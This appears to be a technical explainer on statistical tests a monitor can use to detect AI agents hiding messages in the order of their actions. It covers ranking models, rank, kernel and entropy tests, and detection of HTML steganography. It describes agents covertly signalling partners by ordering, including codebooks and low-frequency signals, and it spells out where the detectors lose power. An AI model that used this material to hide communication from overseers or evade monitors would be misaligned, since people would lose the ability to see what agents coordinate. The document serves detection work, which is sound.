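Separating similar routines can take very many lists. Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, prove that the number can grow at least as fast as (1/μ)²ᵏ⁻¹ for k routines, where μ measures how far apart the routines' distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With μ = 0.1, this growth implies on the order of 1,000 lists for two routines and 100,000 for three.

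A monitor can have the wrong routines and still assign nearly the right probability to each ordering. Liu and Moitra's proof, for example, uses two mixtures whose routines differ but whose overall distributions are almost the same. The mistake would matter if the agent's workload changed, say because urgent orders became more common, since the monitor would then reweight routines that the agent doesn't have.

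Adding routines always improves the fit to the reference lists. With enough of them, every observed ordering gets its own routine, and the monitor again has only a frequency table. The monitor should therefore judge a model by the probabilities it gives to signal-free runs held out from fitting.

### Precedence rules

If supplier B's form requires supplier A's quote, the monitor has to set the probability of every list with B before A to zero, or close to it, and scale up the probabilities of the other lists. In the five-supplier example, lists with A before B have a total probability of 0.77, so the probability of the habitual order rises from 0.27 to 0.27 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.35. This assumes that the rule doesn't change the agent's preferences among the permitted orderings.

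It is less clear how often an agent with no preferences would produce each ordering that such rules permit. The cloud task described earlier allows one ordering that creates the switch before the security group and two that create the group first. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024), a paper on inferring hierarchies from lists, treats all permitted orderings as equally likely in its basic model, which would give each of the three a probability of one third. But an agent that picks with equal probability among the actions available at each step would create the switch first half the time and produce each of the other two orderings a quarter of the time. A monitor that assumed all three orderings were equally likely could mistake this harmless pattern for a preference.

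Li and colleagues use a version of the Plackett-Luce model in which the agent chooses only among actions whose prerequisites are complete. An action gets more weight if more of the remaining actions depend on it. At one setting, the model gives the three orderings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It also includes a small slip rate, so an ordering that breaks an inferred rule is very unlikely but not impossible. They chose these weights for convenience and don't claim that agents think this way, so a monitor would do better to estimate the weights from the agent's own runs.

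The monitor shouldn't derive the rules from a simple majority in the pairwise table. On the cloud tasks, Li and colleagues tested a method that declares a rule whenever one action precedes another in more than half the runs. Because this method treated habits as rules, only 22% of the successful runs obeyed all the rules it inferred, even when the records showed every free pair in both orders. The figure for Li and colleagues' own method was 85%.

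When an action occurs more than once in a run, Li and colleagues treat each occurrence as a separate item, so two searches become "search 1" and "search 2". This adds another precedence rule, since the first search always comes before the second.

### Missing items and lists of different lengths

A supplier may be missing from a list because it wasn't eligible for the job, or because the buyer had enough quotes and stopped before reaching it. Turner and colleagues explain that the two cases need different calculations in the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose the buyer queries A, C and D in that order, with the weights above. If only those three were eligible, the probability of that order is 16/22 × 4/6 = 48%. If all five were eligible and the buyer stopped after three, the probability is 16/31 × 4/15 × 2/11 = 2.5%, because the buyer also passed over B twice. The monitor can't tell which case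 applies from the query log alone, so it needs the list of eligible suppliers for each run.

Missing items are harder to handle in a Mallows model. If B is ineligible, A and C become neighbours in the habitual order. A new four-item model with a dispersion of 0.3 would put A before C 77% of the time, but the original five-item model does so 89% of the time. Crispino and colleagues keep the full model and consider every complete ordering that agrees with the partial one, weighting each by its probability. When more than about ten items are missing, this takes too much time and memory, so they fill the gaps with random draws from the model.

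Using one dispersion for lists of different lengths can also mislead a monitor. Boehmer and colleagues warn that the same value describes a more regular agent when the list is longer. At a dispersion of 0.3, a five-item list has 14% of its pairs reversed on average, a ten-item list 8% and a twenty-item list 4%. A ten-item list would need a dispersion of about 0.45 to reach 14%.

Boehmer and colleagues checked this on American college football rankings, Spotify charts and Tour de France stages. In all three, disagreement adjusted for length stayed about the same as the lists got longer. The estimated dispersion of the Spotify charts therefore rose from around 0.6 for charts of 50 to 60 songs to around 0.8 for charts of 160, even though the longer charts were about as regular as the shorter ones. They recommend specifying the average distance as a fraction of its value for random orderings.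 In the five-supplier example, this fraction is 1.39 ÷ 5 = 0.28.

If an agent behaves like these data sets, a monitor that uses the five-item dispersion of 0.3 for ten-item lists will predict an average of 3.5 reversed pairs, when the actual average is about 6.2. It could wrongly flag the difference as a signal. None of the three data sets comes from AI agents, and Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary dispersion may suit cases where longer lists only add less-preferred items at the end. Estimating the dispersion separately for each list length is safest.

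### Past logs and replays

Past logs record what the agent did in real work, and they take no extra work to collect. But a real prompt seldom occurs twice, so the monitor has to pool runs from different tasks and assume that the agent's ordering habits carry over between them. Logs can also be outdated or already contain hidden signals.

A monitor can instead replay one prompt many times to the same model and record the orderings. This keeps the task, the wording and any lists in the prompt constant. For an agent that uses tools, the monitor also has to supply the same tool results each time, preferably from recordings so that the replays don't send real queries to suppliers.

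Replays give good estimates of how likely common orderings are, but poor estimates for rare ones. With 100 replays, the standard error for an ordering with a true probability of 0.27 is about 0.04. If an ordering never occurs in 100 replays, its true probability could still be as high as 0.03. The monitor can improve its estimates for rare orderings by fitting one of the models above to the replays.

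How busy the server is can also affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Then 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City". After Thinking Machines replaced the calculations responsible with versions that don't depend on how many requests the server is processing together, all 1,000 answers were the same. A monitor that replays prompts on a quiet test server may therefore get a slightly different mix of orderings than the agent produces on a busy one.

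Replaying the agent on the same prompt can also reproduce the signal. If the prompt contains the agent's agreement with its partner, or a message from which the agent works out what to send, the signal will appear in the replays and the monitor will mistake it for part of the agent's normal ordering. The monitor needs a version of the prompt without that material, which it can prepare only if it recognises the material.

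### The model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A monitor with access to these probabilities can calculate the probability of an ordering without waiting for it to occur. It multiplies the probability of the first item, given the prompt, by that of the second item, given the prompt and the first item, and so on to the end of the list. For five suppliers, it can do this for all 120 orderings and then scale the results to add up to 1. Like Plackett-Luce, this method goes one pick at a time, but each probability can depend on the prompt and all earlier picks, so it can capture themed groups and the effect of the order of items in the prompt.

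The monitor has to use the same temperature as the agent, since a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely items. It also has to add up the probabilities of different ways of writing the same choice, such as a supplier's full and shortened names.

These probabilities vary slightly even between identical runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran small open models 50 times on each prompt and compared the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and larger in between. A free choice between two suppliers is likely to fall in that middle range. If the probability of picking supplier A moved from 0.50 to 0.55, the evidence from that pick would change by 0.14 bits. This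 is small for one pick, but a monitor that adds up evidence over many lists should average the probabilities over several runs.

The difficulty is more serious when a model reasons in text before it acts. Once it has written that it will query C first and then A, the probability that it does so is close to 1, whatever made it choose that order. If the monitor calculated probabilities after that text, almost any ordering would look normal. The monitor has to generate many fresh passages of reasoning from the original prompt, calculate the probability of the ordering after each one, and take the average. This takes nearly as much computation as replaying the prompt.

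## Which rank statistics can show that the ordering has changed?

To check a new batch of lists against the reference distribution, the monitor reduces the batch to one number, called a test statistic. It then works out how often signal-free lists would produce a number at least as extreme. Statisticians developed most of these methods for rankings that people make, such as survey answers. Experiments have tested them on simulated lists, surveys and web pages rather than on AI agents.

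### Distance from the habitual order

The list C, A, D, B, E has a Kendall distance of 3 from alphabetical order, because three pairs appear in reverse. *Antithetic and Monte Carlo kernel estimators for partial rankings* (Lomeli, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) describes several other ways to measure the difference. Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each item has moved. Here A has moved one place, B two, C two, D one and E none, so the footrule is 6. The Hamming distance is the number of items out of their usual position, which is 4 here.

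Spearman's rank correlation uses the squares of the same moves, which add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 10. For n items, it converts this sum to a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order):

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) ÷ (n³ − n) = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5.

| Measure | C, A, D, B, E | C, B, A, E, D | E, A, B, C, D | Average for uniformly random lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall distance | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
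| Spearman's footrule | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of squared moves | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamming distance | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The second and third lists have the same Kendall distance, but Spearman's correlation squares each supplier's change in position, which gives far more weight to E's long move from last place to first. By that measure, E, A, B, C, D is no closer to alphabetical order than an average random list, although only one supplier has moved relative to the others. If an agent has a harmless habit of sometimes starting with its last supplier, Kendall distance is the safer choice.

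Statistical software often reports a p-value with a rank correlation. This is usually the probability of a correlation at least this extreme if the two orderings were unrelated. That is the wrong null hypothesis for an agent with a habitual order, because the monitor needs to know how often the innocent agent would stray this far from that order. For the buyer from the Mallows example, with a dispersion of 0.3, about 17.5% of lists have a distance of 3 or more, so the list C, A, D, B, E, which has a distance of 3, is no reason for suspicion on its own.

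### Testing the average distance

The evidence becomes stronger over many lists. Suppose this buyer starts to signal in 10% of its lists, and uses all 120 orderings equally often in those. Its average distance from alphabetical order rises from 1.39 to

0.9 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.75.

The distances also become more spread out. Their variance was 1.56 and is now

0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 4.17 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (5 − 1.39)² = 3.00,

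where the last term reflects the gap between the averages of the two kinds of list. The standard deviation therefore rises from 1.25 to 1.73.

The average over N independent lists has a standard error of 1.25/√N without the signal and 1.73/√N with it. If N is large, both averages roughly follow a normal distribution. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor puts the threshold 2.33 standard errors above 1.39. For a power of 90%, the signalling buyer's average of 1.75 has to lie 1.28 of its own standard errors above that threshold. Both conditions hold when

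1.75 − 1.39 = (2.33 × 1.25 + 1.28 × 1.73) ÷ √N.

This gives √N ≈ 14.2, so the monitor needs about 200 lists, and the threshold is an average distance of 1.59. It would need about 720 lists if only 5% carried a signal, and about 60 if 20% did. These figures assume that the monitor knows the innocent buyer's average exactly.

In *Identity testing for Mallows model*, Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues give a test based on the total Kendall distance for cases where the habitual order is known and only the dispersion can change. They prove that no other unbiased test with the same false-positive rate has more power. An unbiased test never flags a changed agent less often than an unchanged one. Their test raises an alarm if the total is unusually low or unusually high, so it also catches an agent that becomes more regular.

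The proof doesn't cover the buyer that signals in 10% of its lists, because a mixture of habitual and uniformly random lists isn't a Mallows model. Here the monitor can do slightly better by counting the lists with five or more reversed pairs. Such lists make up 2% of the innocent buyer's lists but 59% of uniformly random ones. In 200 lists, the monitor should see about four from an innocent buyer and 15 from the signalling one. An alarm at ten or more would have a false-positive rate of about 0.7% and a power of about 95%. But this test relies on the model's probabilities for rare lists, which are the hardest to estimate.

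A test of the average can miss a change in the spread of distances. For example, a buyer whose lists were all at distance 1 or 2 could also average 1.39 but would never use exact alphabetical order, which the innocent buyer uses 27% of the time. The monitor should therefore also compare the share of lists at each distance with the reference distribution.

### Counting positions

The chi-square test compares observed counts with expected ones. For each category, it takes the difference between the two counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The statistic χ² is the sum of these results. The monitor can apply the test to the positions of a single item.

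Under the reference distribution, supplier A comes first in 70.2% of lists, second in 21.1% and later in 8.8%. The test combines positions three to five because A should come last in only about one in 200 lists, and the usual chi-square approximation is unreliable when expected counts are very small. The table compares the innocent buyer's expected counts with the average counts for the buyer that signals in 10% of its lists.

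| Position of A in 200 lists | Expected without a signal | Average with the signal | Contribution to χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 140.3 | 130.3 | 0.72 |
| Second | 42.1 | 41.9 | 0.00 |
| Third to fifth | 17.6 | 27.8 | 5.97 |

The contributions add up to 6.7. With three categories, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% is 9.2, so a batch with exactly these average counts wouldn't trigger an alarm. Because counts vary by chance, the statistic would exceed the threshold in about 40% of batches, compared with about 90% for the test of average distance. The position test is weaker here because it uses A's position but ignores the order of the other four suppliers.

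The position test does better when a change doesn't affect the average distance. Suppose a buyer used to shuffle its five suppliers evenly but now, as in the earlier example, lists them alphabetically half the time and in reverse alphabetical order the other half. Its average distance is still 5, but supplier C now comes third in every list instead of 20% of them, so a few lists are enough to show the change.

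Testing each of the five items separately gives the monitor five chances of a false alarm, but testing each at the 0.2% level keeps the overall rate at or below 1%. If the agent should be using all orderings equally often, the monitor can instead test all 25 cells of the position table together. It adds up their contributions, multiplies the sum by 4/5 and compares it with the chi-square distribution with 16 degrees of freedom. The sum needs this adjustment because the cells aren't independent; if A comes first in a list, no other supplier can.

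### Permutation tests

Instead of relying on a model of normal ordering, the monitor can compare the suspect lists directly with lists from control episodes. A permutation test finds out how large a difference would arise by chance. Despite the name, the test shuffles the labels "control" and "suspect" among the lists and leaves the order of items within each list alone. It works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the average distance of the suspect lists minus that of the control lists, and calculate it.
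2. Put all the lists together and assign the labels again at random, keeping the two groups the same size.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled labels gave a result at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one to get the p-value.

If the agent sends no signal and nothing else has changed, the labels are arbitrary, so the real result should be no more extreme than the shuffled ones.

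Suppose four control lists have distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 from alphabetical order, and four suspect lists have distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5. There are only 70 ways to choose four of the eight lists as the suspect ones, so the monitor can check them all instead of shuffling at random. The suspect distances add up to 14. Only one other choice reaches 14, the one that swaps the two lists with a distance of 2, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or about 2.9%. With four lists in each group, the p-value can't be lower than 1 ÷ 70, or 1.4%, so even a perfect separation couldn't justify an alarm at a false-positive rate of 1%. Five lists in each group allow 252 choices and a p-value as low as 0.4%.

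The number of random shuffles also limits the result. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%.

The monitor needs more suspect lists when it has to estimate the reference distribution from control lists. In the example with a signal in 10% of lists, a normal approximation gives about 460 suspect lists and 460 control lists for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. With ten times as many control lists as suspect lists, the monitor needs about 230 suspect lists, close to the 200 it would need if the reference distribution were known. Extra control runs are therefore worthwhile when suspect lists are scarce.

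The labels must be interchangeable when there is no signal. If the control lists came from routine orders and the suspect ones from urgent orders, the test could detect the difference in workload. The monitor can avoid this by shuffling labels only among lists from the same kind of order. If the agent tends to repeat its previous ordering within a session, the monitor should give all the lists from a session the same label and shuffle the labels between sessions.

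### Comparing two sets of lists with a kernel

Average distance depends on a habitual order, and an agent may not have one. A kernel test needs only a measure of how similar two lists are, known as a kernel. Mania, Ramdas and colleagues (2017), in *On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings*, study such tests for complete orderings. For control lists a₁ to aₘ, suspect lists b₁ to bₙ and kernel k, the statistic is

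T = average of k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + average of k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − 2 × average of k(aᵢ, bⱼ).

The first two averages run over all pairs of different lists within a group, and the third over all pairs with one list from each group. If both groups come from the same distribution, lists are about as similar across groups as within them, and T is close to zero. A large T means the groups differ, and the monitor can set the threshold for T with a permutation test.

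Mania and colleagues compare two kernels. The Kendall kernel takes the number of pairs of items that two lists place in the same order, subtracts the number they place in opposite order, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. The Mallows kernel is exp(−νd), where d is the Kendall distance (the number of pairs in opposite order) and ν is a number the monitor chooses. Each additional reversed pair multiplies the similarity by e^(−ν), much as it does the probability in a Mallows model, but the test doesn't assume the agent follows that model.

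The Kendall kernel can detect a change in ordering only if the change affects how often some item comes before another. To calculate the kernel, the monitor can turn each list into a row of numbers, one for each pair of items, with +1 if the pair is in alphabetical order and −1 if it isn't. The kernel is the average product of the corresponding numbers in two rows. Because T averages over many lists, it depends only on each group's average row, which contains the same information as the group's pairwise precedence table. Mania and colleagues prove that the expected value of T is zero whenever the two groups have the same pairwise frequencies.

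With three items, the control lists might use all six orderings equally often, while the suspect lists are A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. In both groups, every item comes before every other item 50% of the time. Two suspect lists are equally likely to be identical (similarity 1) or reversed (similarity −1), so their average similarity is 0. The average is also 0 between two control lists and between a control list and a suspect list. The expected value of T is therefore 0, and collecting more lists won't help it detect the difference.

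The Mallows kernel separates the two groups. Let ν be 0.69, so that each reversed pair halves the similarity. Two suspect lists have a similarity of 1 or 1/8, which averages 0.5625. For any list of three items, one ordering is at distance 0, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. The average similarity between a control list and any other list is therefore (1 + 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 1/8) ÷ 6 = 0.4375. The expected value of T is

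0.4375 + 0.5625 − 2 × 0.4375 = 0.125.

Mania and colleagues prove in general that, with the Mallows kernel, the expected value of T is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Kendall kernel, by contrast, depends only on pairwise frequencies. Five items have ten of these, but describing a distribution over the 120 orderings takes 119 numbers, so the distribution can change in 109 independent ways that the Kendall kernel cannot detect.

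Mania and colleagues tested the Kendall and Mallows kernels in a simulation with five items. In one group of lists, every ordering was equally likely. The other group came from a distribution whose pairwise frequencies differed from 50% by a set amount. Each group had between 10 and 300 lists. For each setting, the researchers generated 1,000 data sets and used 200 shuffles to set a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The Kendall kernel's power rose with the size of the difference, and at some sample sizes doubling the difference roughly quadrupled the power. When the distributions differed but their pairwise frequencies were the same, its power stayed at 5%, no better than chance. The Mallows kernel could still detect the difference, and did so more often with a larger ν.

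A larger ν makes similarity fall faster with distance, so only nearly identical lists count as similar. Such pairs are rare among varied lists, which makes T vary more by chance. The Kendall kernel can need fewer lists when the change does affect pairwise frequencies. Mania and colleagues found this with a European survey in which people ranked six sources of science news. They drew random samples from two groups and used 400 shuffles to test whether the groups' rankings differed.

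| Groups compared | People per group | p-value, Kendall kernel | p-value, Mallows kernel (ν = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | 300 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Men and women | 600 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Up to 40 and over 40 | 30 | 0.007 | 0.477 |
| Up to 40 and over 40 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The p-values of 0.002 are about as low as 400 shuffles allow. With 30 people from each age group, the test using the Kendall kernel detected a clear difference, while the one using the Mallows kernel detected none. If the kind of change isn't known in advance, a monitor can run both tests at a false-positive rate of 0.5% each, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%.

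Both kernels need complete lists. For a partial list, Lomeli and colleagues average the kernel over the complete orderings consistent with it, or over a random sample of them. Crispino and colleagues do something similar when fitting a Mallows model.

### How many lists a test needs

The number of lists needed to detect the signal depends on how much the signal changes the distribution of orderings. Researchers often measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of orderings. For the buyer that signals in 10% of its lists, the difference is largest for the set of lists with three or more reversed pairs. These make up 17.5% of the lists without the signal and 24.6% with it, so the total variation distance is about 0.07.

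To detect any distribution at least ε away from a known reference distribution, a monitor needs a number of lists proportional to √(n!)/ε² for n items, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain in their paper on identity testing. If the monitor assumes that the lists come from a Mallows model with a known habitual order, and tests only the dispersion, the number grows as 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, this assumption reduces the number of lists by a factor of about 11 for five items and about 1,900 for ten. With or without it, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many lists.

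This advantage disappears if the signal changes the orderings in some other way. For example, a test of the dispersion may not detect that two orderings at the same distance from the habitual one have become unequally common. The monitor would have to test for that separately, with enough lists to estimate how common each of the two is.

If the habitual order may have changed, Busa-Fekete and colleagues use half of the lists to estimate it, sorting the items by average position. The test raises an alarm if this estimate differs from the reference order. Otherwise, it uses the remaining lists to test the dispersion. In their simulations, about 100 lists were enough to recover the habitual order with high probability for 5 to 10,000 items, as long as the dispersion was at most 0.5.

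A single long list can be enough to test the dispersion, because 100 items provide 4,950 pairs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested this on simulated lists of 100 and 1,000 items and detected changes about as well as with many lists of up to 30 items. This could help with an agent that ranks hundreds of documents. An agent that queries five suppliers provides only ten pairs per list, so the monitor has to wait for more lists.

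The monitor may also want to check that an agent uses all orderings equally often, for example because its instructions tell it to shuffle. *Private and Non-private Uniformity Testing for Ranking Data* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and Zampetakis) shows that two lists can be enough if they are long. Two uniformly random lists of n items are n(n − 1)/4 apart on average, while two lists from an agent with a habitual order tend to be closer. The monitor doesn't need to know that order. In a simulation with 10,000 items, this test detected a dispersion of 0.99998 every time.

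Short lists provide much less evidence. For ten items, the paper's simulation used 10,000 lists and a different test, which compares separate pairs of items. The paper also considers only departures that follow a Mallows model. For any other departure from uniform shuffling, the number of lists the monitor needs again grows as √(n!).

### Position tests on web pages

These statistics have come closest to a field test on web pages with messages hidden in the order of their HTML attributes. Sedeeq, Coenen and Lisitsa (2016), in *A Statistical Approach to the Detection of HTML Attribute Permutation Steganography*, calculate the variance of each attribute's position across a page, then take the square root of the sum of these variances. A hidden message usually makes the result larger, because attributes that normally stay in one place start to move.

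The statistic varies too much between web pages for one threshold to work for all of them. *HTML Steganography Algorithms and Detection Methods* (Sedeeq, 2018) reports values of 2.41 for Stack Overflow's unmodified home page and 6.77 for Amazon's. Sedeeq therefore sets a threshold for each page by saving it every two hours for a week, hiding messages in copies, and choosing a value between the statistic's average with a message and its average without one.

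Sedeeq's results for the home page of IEEE, an engineering association, show how much detection depends on the threshold. Five untouched versions of the page scored between 5.83 and 5.94. Five versions with hidden messages scored from 6.05, when the message filled 10% of the page's capacity, to 6.56, when it filled 50%. A threshold of 6.04 separated the two groups. At 6.43 the detector missed three of the five messages, and at 5.91 it flagged two untouched versions. When the threshold was set halfway between the average scores of pages with and without messages, the detector missed one message if the training messages filled 40% of capacity and three if they filled 60%.

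An earlier detector, by Jian-feng and colleagues (2014), combines the variance of an attribute's positions with the distance between its mean position on the suspect page and its mean position on reference pages. A support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to separate two classes, then labels the page. The reported detection rates range from 72.4% to 84.6%. However, Sedeeq and colleagues had no English translation of the paper and couldn't establish what setting the rates came from or whether the experiment accounted for message size. The rates therefore don't show the detector's power at a known false-positive rate.

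Sedeeq, Coenen and Lisitsa, in *Attribute Permutation Steganography Detection using Attribute Position Changes Count*, later tested this approach on the home pages of 74 popular websites, half of them with hidden messages. They tried three ways of hiding the messages and three learning programs. Jian-feng and colleagues' statistics gave the right label for 75.5% to 92.0% of pages, depending on the combination. Polak and Kotulski's statistic, the share of pairs in the less common order, was right for only 44% to 75% of pages, when guessing would be right for about 50%. Sedeeq and colleagues suggest it did worse because it was designed to follow one page over time, whereas their test looked at each page once.

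Sedeeq and colleagues' own statistic did best overall, scoring 88.8% to 96.1%. It counts how often an attribute's position changes from one tag containing it to the next. In one of their illustrations, an attribute comes first in eleven tags and then second in four, which counts as one change. After a message is hidden in the page, the attribute's position changes 11 times. A table of positions doesn't record when each position occurred, so it can't distinguish one lasting switch from constant movement. An agent that adopts a new routine would also produce one lasting switch, so a monitor could use the same count to distinguish a new routine from a signal that varies from list to list.

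These accuracies are hard to compare with the false-positive rates a monitor needs. Only 37 of the 74 pages were free of messages. Even if a detector had flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 8%, at 95% confidence.

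## What do entropy and compression tests measure?

An entropy test measures how unpredictable the suspect lists are, whichever orderings the agent uses. The monitor then checks whether that figure is normal for the agent. A compression test measures much the same thing with ordinary file-compression software. The tests described so far instead compare an agent's lists with a habitual order or a set of control lists. The main experiments on entropy and compression tests come from network security, and most concern the timing of packets, not their order.

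### Too random or too regular

For an agent that follows a Mallows model,

entropy = log₂ Z + average Kendall distance × log₂(1 ÷ θ).

For the buyer with a dispersion of 0.3, this gives an entropy of 1.87 + 1.39 × 1.74 = 4.28 bits. Uniformly random orderings of five suppliers have an entropy of 6.91 bits.

Encrypted messages usually raise the entropy of an agent with firm habits. Encryption turns a message into bits that look random, and a buyer that encodes those bits in the order of its lists will use all 120 possible orders about equally often. The buyer's entropy is 6.91 bits when every list carries a message and 4.77 bits when 10% of them do.

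A short codebook lowers the entropy. Suppose the buyer uses alphabetical order to tell its partner to bid and reverse alphabetical order to tell it not to, each half the time. The entropy of its orderings is then 1 bit, far below normal. A monitor that flags only unusually random orderings would miss this buyer, so it needs a lower entropy threshold as well as an upper one. Setting each threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.5% keeps the overall rate at 1%.

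Some evidence suggests that AI agents' output becomes more regular when they signal. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four simple games. In one condition, each agent had to communicate by writing ten numbers, with no code supplied. In another, the agents wrote ten numbers for no stated purpose, and in a third, a random-number generator produced the numbers. The researchers scaled entropy so that 1 meant every symbol was equally common. In single-round games with decimal numbers, the generator scored 0.98, the agents without a purpose scored about 0.96, and the agents told to communicate scored between 0.39 and 0.54, depending on the game. With hexadecimal numbers, the agents told to communicate scored between 0.84 and 0.93.

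These agents were choosing numbers, which can repeat, and nobody had asked them to hide anything. Low entropy also doesn't show that a message got through. In the game Snowdrift, the type of communication had no discernible effect on how often the agents cooperated. The result is still a reason to take the lower threshold seriously, because a monitor expecting only encrypted signals would have checked for high entropy instead of low.

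An unusual entropy can also have a harmless cause. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes entropy as a routine measurement for AI agents. According to Arigbabu, low entropy may come from an agent that suits a stable task or from one that is too rigid, and high entropy may come from useful exploration or from confusion. Arigbabu recommends inspecting the log when entropy changes suddenly.

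Ordering can also be abnormal when its entropy is normal. If the buyer's usual order changed from alphabetical to reverse alphabetical, its entropy would still be 4.28 bits, but its average distance from alphabetical order would rise from 1.39 to 8.61.

### Measuring the ordering, not the actions

Several quantities used to monitor agents are called entropy, and some of them don't depend on order. Arigbabu's action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its steps over different types of action. If each query counts as a separate type, a buyer that queries five suppliers once each has an action entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits in all 120 possible orders. To detect signals in the order, a monitor needs trajectory entropy, which treats each complete sequence as one outcome.

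A log format can remove variation in an agent's actions before a monitor measures it. Arigbabu tested a study-planning agent on three tasks in each of two software frameworks. All six runs had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, and the trajectory entropy was zero in both frameworks. But the software had converted every run into the same five planning steps, so Arigbabu warns that the result doesn't show the two systems behave identically. Six runs would also be too few to establish that.

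### Why a short log makes an agent look too regular

The simplest estimate of entropy uses the share of lists in which each ordering occurred:

estimated entropy = −Σ (share × log₂ share).

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that this plug-in estimate is too low on average. One reason is that the sample may miss orderings the agent uses only occasionally, and the formula assigns them zero probability. The estimate also can't exceed log₂ N for N lists. If 20 lists are all different, it is 4.32 bits, even if the agent shuffles evenly and its true entropy is 6.91 bits.

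For large samples, the average shortfall is approximately

(K − 1) ÷ (2N × ln 2) bits,

where K is the number of orderings the agent can produce. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. The monitor often doesn't know K, so the versions in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) and *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) use the number of different outcomes in the sample. If 20 lists contain 11 different orderings, the correction is 10 ÷ (40 × 0.693) = 0.36 bits.

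The table shows the average estimates for the innocent buyer and for one that shuffles evenly.

| Number of lists | Innocent buyer, plug-in | Innocent buyer, corrected | Even shuffler, plug-in | Even shuffler, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.12 | 3.48 | 4.17 | 4.80 |
| 100 | 3.86 | 4.05 | 5.94 | 6.42 |
| 1,000 | 4.21 | 4.25 | 6.82 | 6.90 |
| True entropy | 4.28 | 4.28 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

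With 20 lists, the shuffler's average plug-in estimate of 4.17 bits is close to the innocent buyer's true entropy of 4.28. A monitor that compared estimates with the true figure would find nothing wrong with the shuffler, while the innocent buyer would look too regular. The monitor should instead estimate entropy from many batches of 20 control lists, so that it compares batches of the same size. These estimates will average 3.12 bits, and the monitor should set its thresholds from them. Ghanem similarly proposes calibrating a related measure, mutual information, on the estimator's outputs for control episodes. Ghanem's proposed detector also uses the entropy of tool-call sequences as an input.

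Matching the batch sizes removes the unfair comparison, but occasional signals remain hard to detect. A signal in 10% of lists raises the true entropy by 0.49 bits. Under a large-sample approximation, detecting this increase with a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power takes about 270 lists, compared with about 200 for the test of average distance. The entropy test would actually need more than 270, because the plug-in estimate underestimates entropy more for the signalling buyer, whose lists include more of the rare orderings.

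The Miller–Madow correction can't make an entropy estimate reliable when the sample is very small. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), the plug-in and corrected estimates both have a worst-case error that doesn't shrink to zero if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of possible outcomes. The sample has to be much larger than that number. Eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so they would require far more than 40,320 lists.

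Other estimators do somewhat better. The same paper describes some that are about as accurate with n samples as the plug-in estimate is with n × ln n. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) presents one whose bias depends only on the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes that haven't yet occurred. The monitor could also add a small imaginary count to every possible ordering, but *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that a poor choice of count can make the estimate worse than the uncorrected one. For example, adding one imaginary list for each of the 120 orderings would outweigh 20 real lists and make almost any buyer look like a shuffler.

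For longer lists, the monitor can record each choice as the number of items skipped, as in the generalised Mallows model, then estimate the entropy of each choice separately and add up the results. With five items, the four choices have five, four, three and two possible values. For 100 lists, the first-order formula gives a shortfall of 0.07 bits for this sum, compared with 0.86 bits for the entropy of whole orderings if all 120 are in use.

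The sum is correct only if the choices are independent, and otherwise it is too high. The buyer with two code orderings skips either 0, 0, 0, 0 or 4, 3, 2, 1 suppliers. Each choice has an entropy of 1 bit, so the sum is 4 bits, which is close to the normal 4.28, but the entropy of the whole ordering is only 1 bit. If an agent may be using a short codebook, the monitor should also count complete orderings. This takes few lists when the agent keeps repeating the same orderings.

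### From one list to the next

An agent's orderings can be individually normal but follow one another in an abnormal way. Suppose an innocent buyer rotates the order of its five suppliers to treat them fairly. Its first list is ABCDE, its second is BCDEA, and so on, returning to ABCDE after EABCD. It uses the five orderings equally often, so the entropy of a single ordering is 2.32 bits. But anyone who has seen the previous list can predict the next one exactly.

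Conditional entropy measures the unpredictability that remains when the previous list is known:

H(next | previous) = H(previous and next together) − H(previous).

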